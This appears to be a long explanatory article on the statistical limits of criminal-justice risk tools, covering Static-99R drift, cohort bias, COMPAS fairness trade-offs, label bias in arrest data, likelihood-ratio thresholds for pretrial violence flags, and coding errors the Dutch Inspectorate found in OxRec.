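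Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was larger on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which leaves more to the assessor's judgement. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that when the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score on the psychopathy checklist was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs. Ordinary measurement error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent. On the Static-99, the corresponding share was 18 to 20 per cent. Detailed scoring rules therefore seem to reduce the bias but not remove it.

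Evaluators can also override a score after calculating it, which usually makes predictions worse. Helmus reviews a Minnesota study of 441 released prisoners in which an actuarial tool other than Static-99R was strongly related to rearrest for sexual offences. A committee including a prison warden, a police officer and a treatment professional saw the tool's results and other information, but the risk levels the committee assigned had little or no relationship to rearrest. In another study, evaluators barely agreed with one another about when an override was needed.

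### Falling rates and old tables

Drift is a change over time in the population, the recorded outcome, the definitions or the thresholds that alters what a score means. Static-99's predicted rates have repeatedly needed correction for drift. Public Safety Canada tells evaluators not to use the rates published in 2003, which it calls obsolete. *Field validity of the STATIC-99 and MnSOST-R among sex offenders* reports on 1,928 men whom officials had screened for possible civil commitment and whom researchers followed for nearly five years on average. The men's reoffending rates were much closer to the rates published in 2009 than to those from 2003. Static-99 also ranked these men less accurately than in most published research.

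The developers lowered the routine predicted five-year rates again in 2021, from 20.5 to 17.6 per cent for a score of 6. Lee and Hanson thought such changes were unlikely to affect many decisions, because the choice of reference group makes a larger difference. The revision also added new samples from California and New Jersey, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall reflects a change over time. An agency benefits from new tables only if it adopts them and checks them locally, and Dutch probation officers have used Static-99R relying on old validation data.

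A prediction can also go out of date for one person, because a man's risk falls the longer he lives in the community without another sexual offence. After 10 to 15 years, most such men are no more likely to commit a sexual offence than people with criminal records for only non-sexual offences. A man's Static-99R score doesn't change during this time, so the workbook includes a chart for lowering his risk level with each period without an offence.

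### Predictions for people born later

The men in a new sample may differ from those in earlier samples in many ways. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) better separated the effect of time in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* by comparing people who had grown up in the same city. They used data on 1,057 people from a representative study of Chicago children. The older group was born between 1979 and 1988 and the younger group in the mid-1990s.

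The researchers trained statistical models on the older group to predict who would be arrested between ages 17 and 24. They then applied the models to the younger group. One model used six well-known risk factors, including sex, self-control and family poverty. Another used 35 characteristics of the person, family and neighbourhood.

| Model | AUC, older group | AUC, younger group | Overprediction in younger group |
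|---|---|---|---|
| 6 risk factors | 0.73 | 0.67 | 89% |
| 35 characteristics | 0.73 | 0.71 | 56% |

An overprediction of 89 per cent means where 10 in 100 young people were arrested, the model predicted about 19. Both models had been almost perfectly calibrated for the older group. The larger model's AUC barely fell, despite the inflated predictions.

Random forests, which can fit much more complicated patterns, gave similar results, so machine learning did not solve the problem. The models overpredicted arrests among Black, Latino and white participants alike. Adding a recent arrest as a predictor reduced the error but did not remove it.

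Scaling every prediction down would not have fully fixed the problem either, because the relationship between some risk factors and arrest had also changed. Family poverty was associated with a higher chance of arrest in the older group but had no clear association in the younger one. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower chance of arrest in the older group and a higher chance in the younger one.

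The rankings also changed, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for inflated rates. The researchers ranked the younger group twice, once with a model trained on the older group and once with a model trained on the younger group. On average, only 53 per cent of the people in the top quarter of one ranking were also in the top quarter of the other. Montana and colleagues attribute this to social change, because different types of model trained on the older group gave much more similar results. But those models were all trained on the same people, and two models trained on separate small samples would disagree to some extent even if society had not changed.

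Arrests in Chicago fell steeply between the older group's youth and the younger group's. An earlier analysis of the same data found that changes in behaviour and changes in policing contributed about equally to the difference. Some of these trends have since levelled off or reversed, so a model trained on the younger group might underpredict arrests among people born even later. The study sampled the general population and recommends similar tests on people who already have criminal records.

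Montana and colleagues recommend frequent updating and note that New York City used a pretrial tool from 2003 to 2020 without updating it. In *Marked by Time* (2026), Sampson, one of Montana's coauthors, disputes the belief that people have a stable propensity to commit crime and that the rules for predicting it never change. In a Vital City essay, *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026), Sampson adds that models must not only be updated but also allow for changes in what each risk factor predicts. This is difficult because nobody can measure how a risk factor works for a new generation until researchers have followed that generation for some years.

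### How little twelve reoffenders can show

Frequent local updating needs enough outcomes to learn from. The Child Pornography Offender Risk Tool (CPORT) estimates the risk that men convicted of child pornography offences will commit another sexual offence. Georgia uses it to help decide who goes on the public sex offender registry. The psychologists Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss criticise it in *A Widely Used Criminal Justice Algorithm For Assessing Child Pornography Recidivism*, published in Scientific American.

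The developers built CPORT from data on 266 men in Ontario, of whom 29 had a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years. They then tested it on 80 more men from Ontario, of whom 12 reoffended. The scores predicted reoffending when the developers included men with missing information, but not when they left those men out.

Any result from such a sample is uncertain. With 12 reoffenders among 80 men, the observed base rate is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 to 24 per cent. If the test produced an AUC of 0.70, a standard approximation would give an interval from about 0.52 to 0.88, which ranges from nearly useless to excellent. Rates for single scores are even more uncertain. If two of ten men with a certain score reoffended, the interval would run from 6 to 51 per cent.

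US federal probation researchers later tested CPORT on 5,700 men released between 2010 and 2016. Five per cent, or about 285, were rearrested for a sexual offence within five years. The researchers found "mediocre prediction", well below the developers' figures, and the federal service decided not to use the tool to set levels of supervision. The developers still consider CPORT defensible. *Sexual Recidivism Norms by CPORT Score* (2026) combines six routine samples to produce predicted rates for each score. The samples cover 956 men from Canada, Europe and the United Kingdom, but none from the United States.

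### Whether a group's rate applies to one person

Even a perfectly estimated table describes groups, while a court has to assess one man. In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that this gap makes actuarial predictions about individuals virtually meaningless. They calculated margins of error for Static-99 and the VRAG for both groups and individuals. For individuals, they used a standard formula for the confidence interval of a proportion, with the sample size set to one. This method gives the man with a score of 4, whose predicted rate is 9.2 per cent, an interval from 0.2 to 83 per cent.

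Critics, including Karl Hanson and Philip Howard in 2010, replied that such intervals do not measure a tool's accuracy. One person either reoffends or does not, so a sample of one always produces a very wide interval. If a million men had the same score and none of them reoffended, the formula would still give the next man an interval from 0 to 79 per cent. By the reasoning behind these intervals, a surgeon could not use the death rate for an operation to tell a patient anything useful.

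The critics were right about the formula, but a better version of the objection is that a group's average doesn't show how risk varies among its members. The workbook gives a confidence interval of 8.4 to 10.1 per cent for the rate among men with a score of 4. Helmus and Thornton explain that people sometimes misread such an interval as the range of an individual's risk, when it measures only how precisely researchers know the group's average. Suppose that 9 in 100 men with a certain score reoffend. The table would be the same whether all 100 had a 9 per cent risk or ten had a 45 per cent risk and the other ninety had 5 per cent.

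*Alice In Actuarial-Land*, a critique of Static-99's changing rates, sets two conditions for applying a group's rate to one person: the sample must represent people like him, and researchers must have measured the outcome uniformly. It argues that Static-99 and Static-99R meet neither condition, and that relying on their rates alone could lead evaluators to overlook dangerous men. The usual remedy is to let clinicians adjust the result, but the evidence on overrides counts against it. Failing the first condition can cause more error than the statistical uncertainty in a group's rate. For a man with a score of 4, the interval around the routine rate is less than two percentage points wide, while switching to the high-risk group raises the prediction by eight points.

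## COMPAS, pretrial tools and the use of arrest as a measure of crime

Evaluators use Static-99R on men already convicted of a crime. Courts in the United States also use risk tools on defendants awaiting trial, to help decide whether to release them. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the number of defendants scored this way at more than a million a year. Most of these tools predict a new arrest, but judges often care most about violence, which is rare in the few months before a trial.

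### Two widely used tools

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool sold by Northpointe. It has 22 scales, and courts mostly use the two for general and violent reoffending. Each gives a score from 1 to 10, which officials usually see as "low", "medium" or "high". The formula is a trade secret. Northpointe designed the general scale to predict any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, so possessing drugs can count the same as robbery. COMPAS's questions include whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood.

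The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the most widely adopted of the newer pretrial tools, is a points system based largely on official records, such as earlier convictions, pending charges and missed court dates. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains that each jurisdiction draws up a release conditions matrix, a table that turns scores into recommendations ranging from release without supervision to release under various conditions. These local choices make the risk labels hard to compare. Across pretrial tools, the predicted probability of rearrest for a "high-risk" defendant ranges from 10 to 42 per cent.

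### The ProPublica dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Its journalists matched the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 with two years of later arrest records, and treated any score above 4 as high risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high-risk score. Among defendants with a new arrest, white defendants were nearly twice as likely as Black defendants to have had a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

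Northpointe replied that the tool had equal positive predictive value (PPV), since a high-risk score was correct about equally often for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp showed that COMPAS was also calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rates of rearrest.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) explained how both sides' figures could be correct. In the Broward data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested. When base rates differ, a tool with equal PPV for both groups cannot also have equal error rates.

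To prove this, let p be the base rate in a group of N people, and let FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.

1. The group contains N × p reoffenders, and the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 60 per cent, that is two wrong flags for every three correct ones.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

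FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates have to differ. Here is an invented example with base rates close to those in Broward County:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
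| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 160 / 600 = 27% |

An agency could lower group A's false positive rate to 27 per cent and keep the PPV at 60 per cent, but it would then miss 60 per cent of group A's reoffenders instead of 40 per cent. If it instead made both error rates equal between the groups, the PPV would be 69 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B. The conflict disappears only if the groups' base rates are equal or the flag is never wrong. For Broward County, Chouldechova calculated that matching the white false positive rate for Black defendants at an equal PPV would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders.

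The algebra does not determine which measure an agency should equalise. If a flag adds a year to a sentence, people in group A of the example who would never have reoffended serve on average 1.6 months more than their counterparts in group B, despite equal PPV, because their false positive rate is 13 points higher. If a flag instead led to a place on a job programme, the same gap would work in group A's favour. Chouldechova suggests that in some cases the best compromise is to let PPV differ a little, since small differences allow much more equal error rates.

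Bao and colleagues point out two faults in the Broward data. People with a new arrest and people without one had follow-up periods of different lengths, and the two-year follow-up often ran past the end of the case, when the defendant was no longer awaiting trial. These faults make the base rates of 51 and 39 per cent unreliable, but the formula holds whatever the true rates are.

### Calibrated to arrest, wrong about crime

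Both sides in 2016 tested COMPAS against rearrest, but most crimes do not lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, a tool can pass every test against arrest data and still be wrong about who offends.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each contain 1,000 released defendants, and 200 in each commit a new offence. Police arrest 60 per cent of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 30 per cent in the second, so the rearrest rates are 12 and 6 per cent. A tool that predicts those rates is perfectly calibrated to rearrest, yet it makes defendants in the first neighbourhood look twice as likely to reoffend as those in the second, when the true rate in both is 20 per cent. Collecting more arrest data would not reveal the error,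 because the predictions already match the arrest rates.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) calls this problem label bias, meaning error in the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The paper shows that giving a model more information can make it worse. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a more heavily policed area. It takes fewer offences to build up the same record there, so that person has probably offended less than the other and will probably offend less in future. But they are also more likely to be caught for any new offence. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore be right to predict more arrests for this person, but its score will wrongly imply that they will commit more crime.

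Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule from this for when to leave out an input. Developers should drop an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. They can check the association with arrests in their data, but they have to assume the association with offending because no criminal justice database records all offending. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, they had to simulate the offending, and the better choice of inputs depended on how strongly they assumed neighbourhood affects behaviour. Extra information generally does help if arrests differ from offending only by random noise.

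Most tools use arrests both as inputs and as the outcome they predict. Researchers also use rearrest to check a tool for racial bias, a step that *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) examines separately from bias in the scores themselves. When scores direct police patrols, the arrest records start to depend on the scores as well.

### The 2026 argument about the cost of fairness

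In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute many researchers' claim that making a tool treat racial groups more equally reduces its accuracy, and so public safety. They base their case on label bias, arguing that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. They trained models on the Broward data and adjusted them until the models labelled about equal shares of Black defendants and other defendants as high risk. Measured accuracy fell by 31 per cent for Black defendants and by 4.5 per cent for the others. They do not consider this a real loss, because accuracy was measured against rearrests, which policing had distorted.

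Their best evidence comes from drug offences. By the survey figures they cite, Black people make up about 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users in the United States but 29 per cent of drug arrests. Police also arrest Black people for marijuana possession at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups use the drug about equally. COMPAS's general scale counts such arrests, so it very likely has label bias.

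But this does not show that the adjusted models predict crime better. Giving each group the same share of high-risk labels would be right if the groups offended at equal rates, which cannot be established from arrest data. An adjustment of the wrong size could replace one error with another. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai show that a model can become less accurate at predicting rearrest without becoming less accurate at predicting reoffending, but they do not show that the adjustment leaves accuracy on reoffending intact.

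Violent crime complicates their case further. Researchers often treat arrests for violence as the least biased measure, because police have less discretion over serious crimes and because victims' descriptions of offenders roughly match the racial make-up of the people arrested. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of the incidents with a white offender and 42 per cent of those with a Black offender, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. The gap was large for aggravated assault (62 against 44 per cent) and robbery (36 against 19 per cent), and small for rape and murder.

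Much of the difference came from where people lived. In Tennessee, police arrested someone for 26 per cent of simple assaults in Memphis and 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each city, arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar, but 89 per cent of the offenders in Memphis were Black, compared with 57 per cent in Nashville. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, but they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

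So label bias can run in either direction, depending on the offence and the place. A tool calibrated to arrests for assault would tend to understate the danger from someone in Memphis relative to someone in Nashville. One calibrated to arrests for rape would understate the danger everywhere, since police made an arrest in fewer than three in ten of the rapes they knew about. These figures also leave out unreported crimes. To measure the size and direction of the bias, an auditor needs a source other than police records. Bao and colleagues mention self-reported offending, which earlier research has found to improve the measurement of violence.

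### Testing COMPAS against age

Another doubt about COMPAS is whether it does much more than identify young people. Such models depend mostly on age and number of earlier offences, and researchers have built simple rules from those two facts that perform about as well as more complex tools. In January 2026, Coston proposed a formal test of discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure should not capture something it was never meant to measure, in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. By this standard, COMPAS should predict rearrest better than it predicts whether a defendant is under 25. Coston does not object to age as an input, but tests whether the score contains a signal beyond it.

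The test works as follows:

1. Rescale the COMPAS score into a probability of rearrest within two years. Separately, rescale the same score into a probability of being under 25.
2. For each defendant, calculate how far each probability was from the truth.
3. Subtract one error from the other, and use a rank test to see whether the errors for rearrest are reliably smaller.

The test assumes that the score predicts age at least as well as rearrest unless the data show otherwise. The p-value was about 1.00, so the data gave no evidence against that assumption. With race in place of age, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 that Coston used because there were two tests. The tests therefore did not establish discriminant validity for COMPAS on either trait. Coston stresses that such a result is inconclusive, because the design limits the risk of wrongly passing a tool and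 so sometimes does not pass a valid one.

Another reason not to read much into the p-value for age is that a rarer trait is easier to guess. Coston rescales the score separately for each outcome to keep differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but some distortion remains. Suppose that 20 per cent of defendants are under 25 and police rearrest 45 per cent. A score made of random numbers would have an average squared error of 0.16 for age and 0.25 for rearrest. A tool with some ability to predict rearrest could fail because of this difference alone.

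The AUCs do not depend on base rates and are more informative. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. So it separates younger from older defendants almost as well as it separates people with a new arrest from people without one. Some overlap is expected because young people are arrested more often. But a court that pays for COMPAS could reasonably ask how much better it predicts rearrest than a list of birth dates and past convictions. Coston's comparison, like most of its kind, covers only people who were free to reoffend.

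### How strong a flag has to be

Even if arrests measured violence perfectly, the rarity of violence would still be a problem. Pollanen defines the outcome as an arrest for a violent felony during pretrial release, and puts the base rate at 2 to 5 per cent in most US jurisdictions. The question is how good a tool must be for at least a given share of its "high risk of violence" flags to be right.

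The answer follows from the formula behind the ProPublica dispute. Since 1 − FNR is the sensitivity, the likelihood ratio (LR) equals (1 − FNR) / FPR, and rearranging the formula gives:

LR = [PPV / (1 − PPV)] × [(1 − p) / p]

So for a PPV of at least a, a tool needs:

LR ≥ [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − p) / p]

At a base rate of 3 per cent, the odds that a person will be arrested for violence are 3 to 97. A flag multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio. For the flag to be right half the time, the resulting odds must be even, so the ratio has to be 97 / 3, or about 32. Pollanen calls this requirement the likelihood ratio wall.

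| Base rate | LR needed for a PPV of 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

Using the Broward data, Pollanen found that COMPAS flagged as high risk for violence 39.6 per cent of the people whom police later arrested for a violent offence and 9.2 per cent of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.1 to 5.8. The base rate in those data was as high as 17.3 per cent because the definition of violence was broader than a violent felony before trial. At that base rate, 47 per cent of the people flagged were later arrested for a violent offence.

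The same flag does much worse at a base rate of 3 per cent. Among 10,000 defendants, the results would be:

| | Violent arrest | No violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 119 | 892 | 1,011 |
| Not flagged | 181 | 8,808 | 8,989 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 119 of the 1,011 flags, about 12 per cent, would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct while still catching the same 119 people, COMPAS would have to flag 1.2 per cent of the others instead of 9.2 per cent.

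This projection assumes that a likelihood ratio measured on one outcome in one Florida county would be the same for a narrower outcome elsewhere, and Singh's earlier warning that sensitivity tends to shift with the base rate applies here too. But the conclusion does not depend on a precise figure. Across the whole confidence interval, about 9 to 15 per cent of flags would be correct. Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6. A statewide validation of the PSA, paid for by its developer, found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 for violent reoffending, which does not suggest a much stronger flag.

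The inequality is exact and applies to any method, including a neural network or a judge's intuition. The claim that no present tool reaches 32 is empirical, and a better source of information could in principle change that. Pollanen doubts that criminal records will be that source, because researchers have already studied them so thoroughly. An agency could also raise the cut-off, which often increases the likelihood ratio. But with AUCs like the PSA's, reaching 32 would require a cut-off so high that the tool flagged very few people and missed most of those who went on to be violent.

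### Why recalibration does not help

A common response to poor predictions is to recalibrate, which means adjusting the probabilities until they match observed rates. Pollanen proves that this does not change the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. The usual recalibration methods keep everyone in the same order, so if the cut-off moves with the scale, the same people stay above it. The sensitivity and the false positive rate therefore stay the same.

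Recalibration can still make a report less misleading, because a judge learns more from "12 per cent" than from "high risk". Pollanen proposes printing such figures next to the label, with a statement that the flag is correct about one time in nine, though this would not make the flags any more accurate.

### How heavier policing lowers the ceiling

Many pretrial tools count entries on a person's record. Pollanen's other main result is that heavy policing lowers the highest PPV these tools can achieve. In heavily policed places, people who will never commit a violent offence collect more entries, so more of them reach the cut-off. This raises the false positive rate and lowers the likelihood ratio, which in turn lowers the maximum PPV. Pollanen calls this the surveillance ceiling.

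To isolate the effect, Pollanen imagines two groups, one more heavily policed than the other, with the same 3 per cent rate of violence, and a tool that counts ten yes-or-no risk markers. People who will be violent have the same pattern of markers in both groups. Among people who will not be violent, each marker appears in 15 per cent of those in the less policed group and 35 per cent of those in the more policed group.

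| | Less policed | More policed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| PPV | 64% | 11% |

The same tool, applied in the same way to two equally violent groups, is correct about two-thirds of the time in one and about one-ninth of the time in the other, even though its formula does not include group membership.

The model is simplified, and its figures come from chosen parameters. The mathematical proof treats the markers as independent, although the worked figures allow for some correlation. Real tools weight their items unequally. The most important assumption is that heavier policing adds markers only to people who will not be violent. It probably also adds some to people who will be, which would raise sensitivity and offset part of the damage. When Pollanen allowed for a modest effect of this kind, the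 gap in PPV shrank from about sixfold to fivefold. A larger effect would shrink it more.

Pollanen also looked for the pattern in Broward County. On average, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high (14.2 against 4.9 per cent). These figures fit the model but support it only weakly, because Chouldechova's formula also implies a higher false positive rate wherever the recorded base rate is higher. Pollanen presents them as an illustration rather than proof that policing caused the difference.

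### What a weak flag can justify

Pollanen concedes some of the replies to this argument, including that useful precision is much easier to reach for common outcomes. Between 20 and 30 per cent of defendants are rearrested for something, and at a base rate of 25 per cent a likelihood ratio of 3 is enough for a flag to be right half the time. But this broader outcome includes drug possession and other offences for which arrest depends most on where police look. A designer can therefore gain precision by predicting any arrest, but the predicted outcome is then further from the violence that worries the judge.

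Another objection is that judges detain the most dangerous defendants, so nobody observes what they would have done if released, and the true base rate may be higher than the recorded one. Pollanen replies that even doubling the rate, from 3 to 6 per cent, would leave the required likelihood ratio at about 16. This is persuasive only if the true rate is not far above 6 per cent. Pollanen supports the reply with a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, which compared strict and lenient judges and found that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. The study provides little evidence about defendants whom almost every judge would detain.

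Whether a flag has to be right half the time is also debatable. US bail law doesn't set that figure, and Pollanen uses it only by analogy with "more likely than not", the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. Federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of dangerousness before detention, a standard that federal judges in one survey put at about 75 per cent on average. Someone who thinks a violent attack is far worse than some months in jail could defend a lower figure. At a PPV of 12 per cent, that person would have to accept jailing between eight and nine people for each violent arrest prevented, even if detention always worked.

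Milder measures need much less justification. In the example of 10,000 defendants, 12 per cent of the flagged group would be arrested for a violent offence, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This sixfold difference is a good reason to give the flagged group more of a supervision officer's time, since the attention does little harm to the 88 per cent who would not be arrested for violence. Pollanen's argument does not rule out such uses. The remedies for missed court dates can be gentler still. Bao and colleagues list text-message reminders, help with transport and free childcare at court, because many people miss hearings through work, travel or scheduling problems rather than flight.

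The PSA's guidelines similarly state that the tool should never be used to recommend detention, but local officials do not always follow them. Cook County, Illinois, adopted the PSA in 2015 and recommended detention for the defendants with the highest scores.

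## OxRec in Dutch probation and seven years of undetected errors

A validation study tests the scores that a tool's published formula produces. Its results apply to an agency only if the agency's software calculates the same scores. Dutch probation officers began using the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, or OxRec, in 2018. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate, found that the software had never calculated the intended score for anyone.

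Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. Their advice includes which conditions, such as treatment or a ban on visiting a certain place, might prevent a new offence. In 2023 and 2024 they used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year.

### How OxRec works

Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec from data on 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch version has 13 inputs: sex, age, length of detention, a current violent offence, an earlier violent offence, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. It predicts the probability of any new offence (general reoffending) and of a new violent offence, within one year and two years. For general reoffending, a risk below 30 per cent is "low" and a risk above 50 per cent is "high".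 For violent reoffending, the limits are 10 and 30 per cent. Risks between the limits are "medium".

Each answer has a weight, which the researchers estimated with Cox regression, a standard statistical method for studying how long it takes until an event happens. The software adds up a person's weights and puts the total, B, into a formula:

risk = 1 − S^exp(c × B)

S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend within the period, and c sets how much weight the total gets. In the Swedish formula, c is 1.

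### Recalibrated but never refitted

Before adopting OxRec, the probation service asked its developers to test it on Dutch data. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) used records of 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 people on probation ("non-prisoners"). Within two years, 44 per cent of the Dutch prisoners had reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of the Swedish prisoners, so the Swedish formula predicted far too many offences. The rate among Dutch non-prisoners was only 28 per cent. The developers therefore estimated new values of S and c for each group.

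| Two-year prediction | S | c | Risk when B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, Swedish formula | 0.2857 | 1 | 71.4% |
| General, Dutch prisoners | 0.4450 | 0.8604 | 55.5% |
| General, Dutch non-prisoners | 0.5612 | 0.7741 | 43.9% |
| Violent, Swedish formula | 0.6775 | 1 | 32.3% |
| Violent, Dutch prisoners | 0.7810 | 0.7644 | 21.9% |
| Violent, Dutch non-prisoners | 0.8166 | 0.6884 | 18.3% |

The Inspectorate describes this as lowering everyone's score in the same way. Strictly, changing c also pulls high and low scores closer together, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. The weights therefore keep their Swedish proportions. In the violence formula, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117, so sex counts about 3.3 times as much as drug misuse. That ratio comes from Swedish prisoners of the 2000s, and recalibration could not change it, however much Dutch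 data was used. Refitting would have re-estimated every weight from Dutch records.

The developers considered refitting unnecessary because, after recalibration, the predicted number of reoffenders matched the observed number. But totals can match even when the weights are wrong. Suppose a model predicts that 30 of 100 employed people and 50 of 100 unemployed people will reoffend, and the true numbers are 20 and 60. Both totals are 80, but the model badly underestimates how much employment matters. The developers also compared predictions with outcomes at different levels of risk, which is a stronger check but can miss the same error if each level mixes employed and unemployed people.

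Fazel and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed each input had the same effect in both countries, and that a tool may need rebuilding where the effects are very different. They had enough data to test this assumption, since about 1,450 of the Dutch prisoners reoffended violently and the developers' own rule of thumb for building a model is at least ten such cases per input.

Recalibration also could not restore the lost discrimination. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.68 in the Netherlands, against about 0.75 in Sweden. Even with the correct formula, the "high" label for violence only weakly separated violent reoffenders from others. Among released prisoners, it applied to 12 per cent of those who reoffended violently and 6 per cent of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 2. Of the prisoners with that label, 27 per cent reoffended violently, compared with 16 per cent of all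 prisoners.

OxRec has done somewhat better elsewhere. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found an AUC of 0.71 among 1,770 people, although the research team also included OxRec's developers. The Inspectorate judged only how the Dutch probation service used OxRec, not the tool's scientific quality.

### Three mistakes in the code

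The Inspectorate read the program code, its version history and the design documents, and found three mistakes that dated from 2018.

1. Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners.
2. The software treated prisoners detained for less than six months as non-prisoners.
3. In the formula for general reoffending, the weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571.

As the table above shows, a prisoner with a total of zero should have had a general risk of 55.5 per cent ("high"), but because of the swap the software gave 43.9 per cent ("medium"). A non-prisoner with the same total was rated "high" instead of "medium". Fazel and colleagues had found that very few non-prisoners should score above 50 per cent. The swap did less harm to the violence scores because the two violence formulas are closer to each other.

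For some prisoners, the second mistake cancelled the first. The software classed someone detained for three months as a non-prisoner, but it mistakenly used the prisoner formula for non-prisoners, so that person got the right formula by accident. This was probably a large group, since 76 per cent of the prisoners in the Dutch validation had spent less than six months in prison.

The wrong drug weight had a smaller effect. For a prisoner with drug problems and a correct total of zero, it lowers the general risk from 55.5 to 53.7 per cent.

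The formulas were public, so a programmer could have found these mistakes without years of follow-up by entering an invented case and comparing the result with a calculation by hand. The Inspectorate found that the probation service had too few software tests to catch the errors, and that no single person or body was responsible for maintaining its algorithms.

A new validation study might have missed the swap if it reported only the AUC for prisoners and the AUC for non-prisoners, because using the wrong formula hardly changes anyone's rank within either group.

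### Missing inputs and changed definitions

The Swedish model had two further inputs, migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch version left out migration background because scoring people by ethnicity would violate the constitution. The developers instead gave everyone an average value, 30.75 per cent of the input's weight, because 30.75 per cent of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background.

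That weight is negative, so in the original model a migration background slightly lowered the predicted risk. For a prisoner whose other weights add up to zero, the full model would give a general risk of 55.5 per cent without a migration background and 51.6 per cent with one. The Dutch version gives 54.3 per cent in both cases. Using an average is reasonable when researchers test a model on a whole population, but the Inspectorate points out that it produces an error for each individual. Refitting the model without the input would have let the other weights adjust.

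The developers had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the formula treats everyone as if they had no such illness. An officer writing about a man with psychosis cannot enter his condition, and his predicted risk comes out too low. In their published formulas, the developers mark this input as missing only from the violence predictions, which suggests that the general predictions never used it.

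Definitions also differed for 11 of the 13 remaining inputs. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch probation officers also count volunteering and looking after children as employment. In the validation, Fazel and colleagues had to use a record of "drinking a lot" in place of a diagnosed alcohol disorder. A weight estimated for one definition may be wrong for another, even if both have the same name on the form.

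The developers suggested that such substitutes might have weakened the Dutch results, and that OxRec could perform better with more exact definitions. They wrote in 2019 that a further test on new cases was under way in the Netherlands. The Inspectorate found that the probation service had not regularly revalidated OxRec since introducing it, and had never retrained it on the data collected since 2018. The service was also using the tool on suspects who had not yet been convicted, a group unlike the Swedish prisoners whose data was used to set the tool's weights.

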